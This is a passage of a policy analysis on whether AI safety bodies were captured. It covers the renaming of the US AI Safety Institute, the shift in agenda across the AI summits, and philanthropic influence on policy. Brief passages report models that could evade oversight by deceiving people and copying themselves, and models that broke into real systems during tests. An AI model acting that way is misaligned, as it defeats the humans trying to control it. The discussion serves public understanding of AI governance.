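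This case should raise suspicion, but the same facts have ordinary explanations. The government said it did not sign the Paris declaration because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. It was already pursuing a law against AI tools made for producing images of child abuse, so a crime team suited its existing plans. Ministers may also have copied a powerful ally unprompted, because they agreed with it or wanted its goodwill. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that American officials acted to bring about the change, and so far nobody has produced any.

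The charge that a stronger party captured the institute and turned it away from catastrophic risk therefore fails, because the institute made no lasting shift of that kind. The charge about bias is unproved. The institute did shift away from bias, the justification was weak, and an outside party plausibly benefited, but there is no evidence of what that party did. Messages between London and Washington about bias or free speech in the weeks before the Munich speech could change that conclusion. So could an early draft of the speech, if it showed that Kyle's officials had planned to drop bias before Trump took office.

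## What did renaming the US AI Safety Institute change?

On 3 June 2025, less than four months after Kyle renamed the British institute, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Since then the center has changed its name again, lost two directors and stopped publishing its test results. But it has also signed new agreements to test advanced models before companies release them, which suggests that it has not given up on safety.

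### Duties kept, dropped and added

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the original institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute was to help write standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also give researchers places to study emerging risks and "address known impacts". A summary by the law firm Akin, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also lists reducing algorithmic discrimination and enabling AI that protects privacy among the institute's tasks.

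The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six duties for the center. The table compares them with the institute's earlier tasks.

| Duty | 2023–2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Listed | Listed |
| Guidelines and standards | For safety and security | Mainly for security |
| Work on national security with other agencies | Listed from November 2024 | Listed |
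| Authenticating AI-generated content | Listed | Not listed |
| Discrimination and privacy | In Akin's summary | Not listed |
| Work with civil society and allied institutes | Listed | Not listed |
| Acting as industry's main contact in government | Not listed | Listed |
| Comparing American AI with that of adversaries | Not listed | Listed |
| Looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI | Not listed | Listed |
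| Opposing foreign regulation of American technology | Not listed | Listed |

The institute emphasized national security before it was renamed. In November 2024, under President Biden, it set up a taskforce with the Pentagon and other agencies to test AI for dangers such as cyberattacks and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce kept growing after the renaming and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

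As in Britain, the clearest losses were in work on present harms. The effect on catastrophic risk is harder to judge. Lutnick told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Neither his list nor the 2023 one mentions loss of control. The "emerging" risks of 2023 could easily include it, but "demonstrable risks" could exclude a danger that nobody has yet observed, and one purpose of safety tests is to find such dangers early. The wording may matter less now that Claude models have broken into real systems during tests.

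Lutnick also complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This was an odd complaint about the institute, because it tested models only with the companies' agreement.

The duty to oppose foreign regulation is the most awkward addition. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* contrasts this duty with the institute's earlier international work, which included talks with allied nations about a level playing field for companies. If the center finds a serious flaw in an American model, foreign regulators can cite it to support the rules the center is supposed to oppose. The center therefore has a reason to play down such findings, but this doesn't prove that it has done so.

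### Two readings of the new name

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, saw little change. In a statement that MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the continuation of "the Institute's core mission under a new name". He pointed to the center's work on security flaws, model testing and the risks of both American and foreign systems, and urged lawmakers to give it enough money and authority. Because the group wants Congress to fund the center, it has a reason to stress that both parties support the mission, but the duties Carson named did survive.

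Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece excerpted by Harvard Kennedy School, read the new name as a sign that national priorities were shifting from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. The institute's leaders had indeed based their 2024 strategy on a different principle, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

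The center's record over the following year supports Carson's reading of what the staff did. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, observers had expected a turn from safety to acceleration, but the center kept testing models. It also asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely. The record supports Carvao's reading of what the government wanted the work for. Users could learn about security flaws from the center's published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and the same tests helped the United States promote its own products. Because one test can serve both purposes, we can't tell which reading is right by counting tests.

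### The center in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, and replaced him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department said it had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, however, reports that the White House stepped in four days into Burns's tenure, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

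That same month, Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. By early May the administration was considering a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). On 5 May the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Companies often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model can do. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had also updated their 2024 testing agreements.

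The turn toward testing did not give the center more power. CyberScoop reported that later in May, hours before the planned signing, Trump postponed an executive order that would have given federal agencies 90 days to test new models. Under the order he signed on 2 June, companies may voluntarily share models up to 30 days before a wider release. The order gave classified testing of cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration had already cut CISA's staff by a third.

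A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center could still test models and share the results inside government.

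Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the halt in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that the center's reports help American researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

The center also had little say in the government's most drastic decision about AI that month. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company said it would disable both for all customers. The center seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders,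 in which the test results had little influence. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization, so its account warrants the same caution about funding as industry's.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that a successor would follow within weeks (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). In November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

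The administration completed its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement with the group.

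By November the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This second renaming is weak evidence about the center's work, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI and the whole federal government has adopted it. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes the same change in the military, and NIST has retitled a general web page on AI from 2017.

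*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cites two former officials who said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It also puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's figure for 2026 is $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan.

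### Industry, values or evidence?

If AI companies had been steering the center, we would expect them to have asked for the changes and gained from them. The June 2025 duties partly fit this pattern, since the center became industry's main contact and an opponent of foreign regulation. The shorter, voluntary testing period in the June 2026 order also fits. But OpenAI called for a stronger center a week before news of the halt, and several companies agreed to hand over models without their usual safeguards. The export controls fit least, because they forced a leading AI company to withdraw two products.

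AI companies are also rivals, so a measure that hurts Anthropic may help its competitors. A critic could accuse a particular company or investor of agenda capture instead of the whole industry, but would need evidence of what that company or investor asked for. OpenAI's support for the center doesn't rule out self-interest either. The center tests by consent and can't enforce anything. A company that expects some form of oversight may well prefer that to a regulator that could fine it.

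The most promising lead is an earlier draft of the press release. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the administration planned to keep "safety" in the name. According to one source who had seen the draft, it gave the center largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. So somebody removed "safety" within weeks and may have rewritten the duties at the same time. It would be worth knowing whether a company requested those edits or Lutnick's staff made them unprompted.

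We would expect an elected government with different values to change the center openly and soon after taking office, without waiting for new evidence. The 2025 renaming fits this pattern. Lutnick announced it less than five months into Trump's term, said it was at the president's direction, and put innovation first. He cited no finding that discrimination or faked content had become less of a problem. Voters can hold a president responsible for such a choice, but Lutnick owed the public a better explanation for what he left out.

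A change of values explains less of what happened in 2026, because the same president's administration went from dismissing safety measures to considering compulsory tests with no election in between. Mythos explains the shift better. Officials met technology and cybersecurity companies in late April to discuss the dangers of advanced models, including Mythos, and the June order deals mainly with cyber abilities. The shift came after the evidence and was the kind of change the evidence supported. The May agreements are weaker support for this explanation, because they built on existing partnerships and the center may have started renegotiating them before Anthropic's announcement.

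Mythos can also explain part of the halt to publication. A detailed report on how a model finds software flaws could help criminals, so even an agency that hadn't been captured would have reason to withhold the dangerous details. But that doesn't justify stopping publication altogether. The center could have released a model's overall score, or continued its reports on Chinese models that anyone can download.

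Rivalry between officials seems to explain the rest of the halt. According to the Journal's account, as reported by Gizmodo, the June order was a victory for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work that the center was already doing. If the dispute was about who controls testing, we would expect the tests to continue while the center lost influence and visibility, which is roughly what happened. Transformer's two sources said in July that the center was still testing models and doing research as it had since the Biden years. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety.

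The charge that industry captured the center is therefore unproved. The 2025 changes benefited companies, but an elected government made them openly, and there is no good evidence that a company arranged them. There is also no evidence that the center gave up on catastrophic risk, since it kept testing for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the center still works on loss of control, especially now that it has stopped publishing.

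### Independence is a separate question

A testing center is independent if it is free to report what it finds, whatever is on its agenda. An elected government may tell the center to study hacking instead of discrimination, but it has no comparable right to tell the staff to report that a dangerous model is safe.

Suppose the center finds that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and a White House adviser who wants the launch to go ahead asks the staff to soften their summary. The center would still be working on biological weapons, with the same staff and the same tests, so a critic who compared its agenda before and after would find nothing wrong. The critic would have good reason to worry, but this isn't agenda capture, and insisting that it is would probably lose the argument.

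The White House arrangement reported in November makes this kind of interference easier. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Events in June give the second view some support, because the center was then far enough from the White House to be ignored. Test results protect people only if someone uses them, so it could be reasonable for the center to give up some distance in exchange for influence.

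That drawback would be easier to accept if the center still published reports. Outsiders could then compare its findings with those of the companies and the British institute, and notice if its conclusions became suspiciously mild. An informal reporting line is also less likely than a written order to leave a record of who asked for what. No evidence has emerged that anyone changed a finding, but the halt in publication removed one of the main ways to discover such a change.

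Losing independence can later change an institute's agenda. If staff learn that results on one subject cause trouble with the White House, they may stop proposing tests on it, much as the coalition's director let a study disappear to protect a grant.

Congress could give the center a mandate that a commerce secretary can't change by press release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which a House committee considered in June, would establish the center in law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorize $20 million a year, twice the center's regular funding. The center would test American and foreign systems for risks to national and economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Critics could then check the center's work against the statute, although the bill doesn't mention discrimination.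 A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million and move the center out of NIST.

The security act would do less for independence. It would include the director in White House discussions of AI policy and let them send assessments straight to the National Security Council. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, who could choose whether to publish any evaluation and would need a company's consent to reveal information it had supplied. A secretary who disliked the center's findings could appoint a director willing to keep them secret, and that director could legally do so.

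## Did the AI summits drop catastrophic risk or correct a narrow agenda?

Governments held four large AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, then co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit with South Korea. France followed with the AI Action Summit in Paris, and India with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe see the changing names as a sign that hosts and companies pushed their concern aside. Others think that a few rich countries set too narrow an agenda for the early summits and that the later ones corrected it. Every summit ended with a public text, so outsiders can check some of these claims.

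### What governments signed

The last column of the table shows the number of paragraphs that mention severe or catastrophic harm, help with chemical or biological weapons, or AI that escapes human control.

| Text | Host's stated aim | Who adopted it | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safe development of the most advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU | 2 |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI | 10 countries and the EU | 0 |
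| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | The same | 27 countries and the EU | 4 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | 61 signatories | 0 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | People, planet and progress | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 |

The source for Britain's aim is the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), and the source for South Korea's is Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. France presented its summit as AI's equivalent of the UN climate conferences, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. India openly sought to move the focus from the risks of advanced models to economic growth and social inclusion, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

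The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It also calls bias, privacy and deceptive content critically important issues, but mostly welcomes other bodies' work on them. One paragraph deals with digital divides and help for developing countries.

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes two texts that treat severe risk differently. The leaders' declaration names no severe danger. The ministers' statement, issued a day later, describes models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight by deceiving people and copying themselves. A critic who compared only the leaders' declarations would conclude that catastrophic risk disappeared from the summit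 texts at Seoul, which is nine months too early.

The Paris summit did drop catastrophic risk. In the slides *Paris AI Summit summary*, Knott found that the summit's statement contained nothing concrete about AI risk or safety and no mention of the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

The change went further in New Delhi. The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration and never in the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026). The Seoul ministers had put six of their 13 themed paragraphs under safety, four under innovation and three under inclusivity. Two of the New Delhi declaration's 14 themed paragraphs concern "secure and trusted AI", and they recommend industry-led voluntary measures and technical solutions, along with policies that enable innovation.

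Access and adoption gained space at the summits, while catastrophic risk and present harms both lost it. The New Delhi text covers retraining for workers and AI's demand for energy, but it contains nothing about bias, privacy or human rights, all of which were in the Bletchley Declaration. Present harms therefore did not push catastrophic risk out of the summits.

### The case for displacement

In Seoul, ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. One threshold might be a model's ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit, but they seem to have since dropped the plan.

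Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported this as a commitment to shared risk thresholds. According to *AI regulation takes backseat*, published after the Paris summit, governments and companies had agreed to define red lines in Paris. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* concludes that Paris ignored Seoul's promises "entirely". The ministers had been more cautious than these accounts suggest, writing only of an "ambition" to develop proposals. But they had set a date, and nobody seems to have explained publicly why it passed without any proposals.

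The omission predates the summit. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) reproduces a draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January 2025, 11 days before the summit opened. The campaigner Andrea Miotti complained that the draft contained nothing about the global security risks of superintelligent AI. Vice President Vance's speech at the summit therefore can't explain the omission, though the drafters may have guessed what the new US government would accept.

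France had its own reasons to prefer a subject other than catastrophic risk. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to present France as Europe's AI leader and to outline large investments, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. Euronews (2025) compared the event to a tech fair and said France had made clear it was open for business. India's summit also attracted money. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the amount at $200 billion, while the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments (NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*).

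These gains give both hosts a motive, but nearly every government that hosts a summit hopes to gain from it, whatever the theme.

The presence of companies is even weaker evidence of capture. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) includes a group photograph of Prime Minister Narendra Modi with the heads of AI companies in New Delhi. But ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had joined the leaders' session at Bletchley, and catastrophic risk dominated that summit. After the Paris summit, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity" and asked for more attention to the technology's risks. To blame companies for the change, a critic would have to show that one of them asked a host to leave safety out.

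*The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, written by Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) for the AI Now Institute, gives a more plausible account. It describes each summit as a tussle between the host's aspirations and political interests and those of the AI industry, in which the original vision of safety became diluted. Because this account doesn't require any one party to have planned the whole shift, it is easier to believe but harder to use as a charge of capture.

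Others who worry about catastrophe shared Amodei's disappointment. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said science showed major risks that leaders needed to take much more seriously (Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025)). The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement, said it almost felt as if the organizers "were trying to undo Bletchley". Although these critics had lost the argument over the agenda, they were right about what the statement left out.

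The reaction to the New Delhi summit was more mixed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called its commitments "not completely inconsequential" and asked governments to build binding laws on them, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

### The case for correction

The Bletchley summit did not fairly represent the people AI affects. On the second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met ten companies to discuss safety testing, so companies had almost as many places as governments. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists no lower-income country among the participants. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the only African states at the wider summit, had no place in the session.

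The later summits involved more countries. Twelve African states endorsed the New Delhi declaration, up from three at Bletchley. But Africa's share of the national signatories rose only from 11% to 14%, because many other countries also signed. Signatures are also a poor measure of influence, since a government can endorse a text that others wrote.

Leaders of small and poor states have asked for more than the chance to sign agreements. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in November 2026 that small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them. She argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese news report). She also said yes when asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in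 an emergency.

The gap in protection between high-income and low-income countries is large. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to cyber incidents and low-income countries have six (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). AI models also perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and a safety test in English could miss both problems.

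These facts make a good case that access is a matter of justice, not a distraction from safety. Suppose an AI agent built in California shuts down the payment system of a small island state. Without specialists who can recognize the attack, or a legal right to have the model switched off, the island has to wait for help from abroad. It needs access to expertise and decision rights for the same reason a richer country needs a safety institute.

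But access can also mean buying products. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) notes that American officials in New Delhi emphasized exporting American chips, cloud services and models. A country that buys all of these may use AI far more without gaining any ability to test or refuse it. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* warns that governments are building critical infrastructure on proprietary systems they cannot audit.

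The New Delhi declaration did little for poorer countries. Governments took note of a charter on access, several sharing platforms, sets of principles and two playbooks, and described most of them as voluntary. No government promised money or computing power in the text. A serious attempt to share AI more fairly would probably have included at least one commitment that required a rich country to give something up.

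The summits also disappointed several people who wanted a broader agenda. In *Governments must act now*, The Elders, a group of former world leaders, had asked governments to broaden AI safety to include AI's social, political and economic impact. Their concerns included surveillance, discrimination and disinformation, none of which is in the New Delhi text. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports complaints that the summit produced no binding safeguards for human rights. After the Paris summit, a participant quoted in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* thought governments had missed the chance to address deep global inequalities. Sustainability campaigners did better. Müller and Spielkamp's *AI Action Summit in Paris* credited the summit with bringing AI's environmental impact into international politics.

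Correcting a narrow agenda required adding new participants and subjects to the summits, but it did not require dropping catastrophic risk. The Seoul ministers had covered severe risks, innovation and help for developing countries in one statement, so the governments in New Delhi could have kept a paragraph on catastrophic risk without cutting anything on access.

The New Delhi declaration may have left out risk and human rights because a milder text is easier to sign. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi declaration, alongside China and Russia. Brookings interprets the endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. If India made the omissions to win over reluctant governments, they were a diplomatic trade and need not reflect a view about which dangers matter most. Drafts showing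 who asked for which deletions would settle this.

### Can a host capture its own summit?

The summits have no statute or permanent membership to serve as a baseline. At Bletchley, governments referred to "future international AI Safety Summits", which suggests they expected safety to remain the theme. Six months later, in Seoul, leaders including those of Britain and the United States looked forward to the "AI Action Summit" in France. By then they had also agreed to treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. The broadening therefore began openly, with the consent of the governments that had started the series.

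Hosts normally choose a summit's theme, so the choice alone isn't capture. The host has an advantage because it invites the guests and oversees the first draft. But guests can stay away, or attend and refuse to sign, as Britain and the United States did in Paris. They depend less on the host than the invented coalition's director did on her funder.

France still falls short on one point when judged by fair procedure, the best standard for a body without an electorate. Twenty-seven countries had planned to put forward proposals on severe risk, but France, the next host, held its summit without those proposals and apparently gave no reason. A host may add subjects to a shared agenda, but it owes the other governments an explanation when it drops work they have already agreed to do.

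That failure doesn't prove capture, because nobody knows whether the governments would have kept the plan if France had asked. By February 2025 the new US administration was hostile to the idea, and shared thresholds would have had little effect without the country where most leading developers are based. Still, the motive, the early draft and the missing explanation make it reasonable to suspect France.

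The charge against India is weaker. India co-chaired the Paris summit, but the series had already moved away from catastrophic risk by the time India hosted its own. India also stated its aim openly and could fairly claim to speak for countries that earlier summits had neglected.

Defenders of the New Delhi agenda should argue from values, because evidence of catastrophic risk was growing. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the change as a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. The second International AI Safety Report came out the same month and included evidence on biological weapons. A government can reasonably put schools and clinics ahead of that danger, but calling the danger theoretical is a poor reason for doing so.

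### Where the safety work went

Some of the work that began at Bletchley and Seoul continued outside the main halls. In New Delhi, a group met at the Canadian Embassy to discuss the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio addressed them by video (QOSHE's *Inside India’s AI Impact Summit* (2026)). Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect spoke at another side event, on both immediate harms and the race toward superintelligent systems, according to Voice&Data's *India summit shifts AI safety concerns from ethics to law*. The network of government testing institutes that leaders proposed in Seoul also continues, under the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

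This continuity weakens the claim that the later summits stopped international work on catastrophic risk, but something may still have been lost. Researchers sharing findings at an embassy can't commit a government to a limit, and only political leaders could have finished the work on thresholds.

The United Nations meanwhile built institutions with far wider membership. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented a preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026, warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened there the same day, with sessions on AI's risks, human oversight and the divide between countries. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in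 a discussion on AI before. The UN was thus able to include the countries missing from Bletchley without abandoning safety.

Macron, who had hosted the summit that left out catastrophic risk, then returned to the subject on 9 November 2026. He convened about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris, in person and by video, and they produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories listed in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) promise to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models. The framework would focus on loss of control and on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format.

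Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut the models down, even during training or internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and accept that laws should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. The text explicitly builds on the safety commitments companies made in Seoul.

CeSIA, a French safety group, objected that the Paris Call is too weak. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), it contains no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories. Developers also agree to support outside testing only "where appropriate", which leaves them a lot of discretion.

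The call returned to Bletchley's subject but also repeated its problem of representation. Sierra Leone's was the only African government among the nine on the Dutch list, and nine companies signed alongside them. People who thought company executives had too much influence in New Delhi should have the same worry about this call. The text also doesn't mention discrimination or privacy.

Macron changed course after AI models had broken into real systems during tests, so the change passes the direction test. It also weakens the charge of capture, because the leader who had most clearly dropped catastrophic risk took it up again after 21 months. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford had warned against assuming that concern about safety was obsolete, since sweeping changes in opinion about AI rarely last. However, a separate meeting in Paris doesn't put catastrophic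 risk back on the original series' agenda, and the next host could still leave it out.

Two weeks after the Paris Call, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres asked governments on 23 November to start work on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply the safeguards, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to develop it within a year.

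The meeting combined two agendas that the earlier summits had treated almost as alternatives. Participants called for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. They also proposed shared regional pools of specialized AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Norway and Finland had already won support from 32 states and the European Commission for a call to control such models.

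Companies have an interest in this combination too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but that its spread, especially in the global South, needed to speed up. Microsoft sells the cloud services that these countries would use. Smith may still be right, but whether poorer countries gain control or just become customers will depend partly on who owns the chips in any computing pool and who can audit the models that run on them.

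Gill described the proposed framework as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not as a treaty or regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to persuade governments to finish the framework. Neither his proposal nor the Paris Call sets the thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul had hoped to discuss by February 2025.

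## Did philanthropic money capture AI policy for catastrophic risk?

Critics in Washington have complained that a wealthy donor put catastrophic risk on the AI policy agenda. This complaint is older than the charge that hosts and companies pushed it off the agenda at the later AI summits. The best-known version is Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy was a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022.

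### Belief and profit

The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks that advised Congress, giving $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and, in the spring of 2023, more than $15 million to RAND for research on AI and biological risks.

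Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the focus on extinction would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the donor's concerns "speculative science fiction". He worried that Congress would make one attempt at AI law and then lose interest.

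The critics also objected to the donor's ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Raji thought licences would entrench the few companies able to meet the requirements, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

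Distorting policy and profiting from it are separate accusations. A donor who sincerely fears a catastrophe can distort policy without profiting, so a critic can drop the profit motive and still have a case. The evidence for that motive was always the weaker part. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked Congress to introduce licensing, but the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it looked "like picking winners". The two companies therefore disagreed about the policy that critics said would enrich them both. Moskovitz also promised to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropy.

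His promise doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a foundation with more money can do more of what its founders want. The conflict has probably grown since. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and wants to advise many more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, describes it as a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely channel for new fortunes from AI companies. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the wealth of Moskovitz and another large safety donor, Jaan Tallinn, depends on AI.

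Some of the gains will go to other causes. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces one such pledge. But a grantmaker whose future budget depends on AI companies has a reason to avoid rules that would ruin those companies. Its reason to fund warnings that their products could kill everyone is less obvious, unless fear of AI helps the companies, as some critics of Anthropic believe.

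### The replies

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that it had no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. Zwetsloot also said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes.

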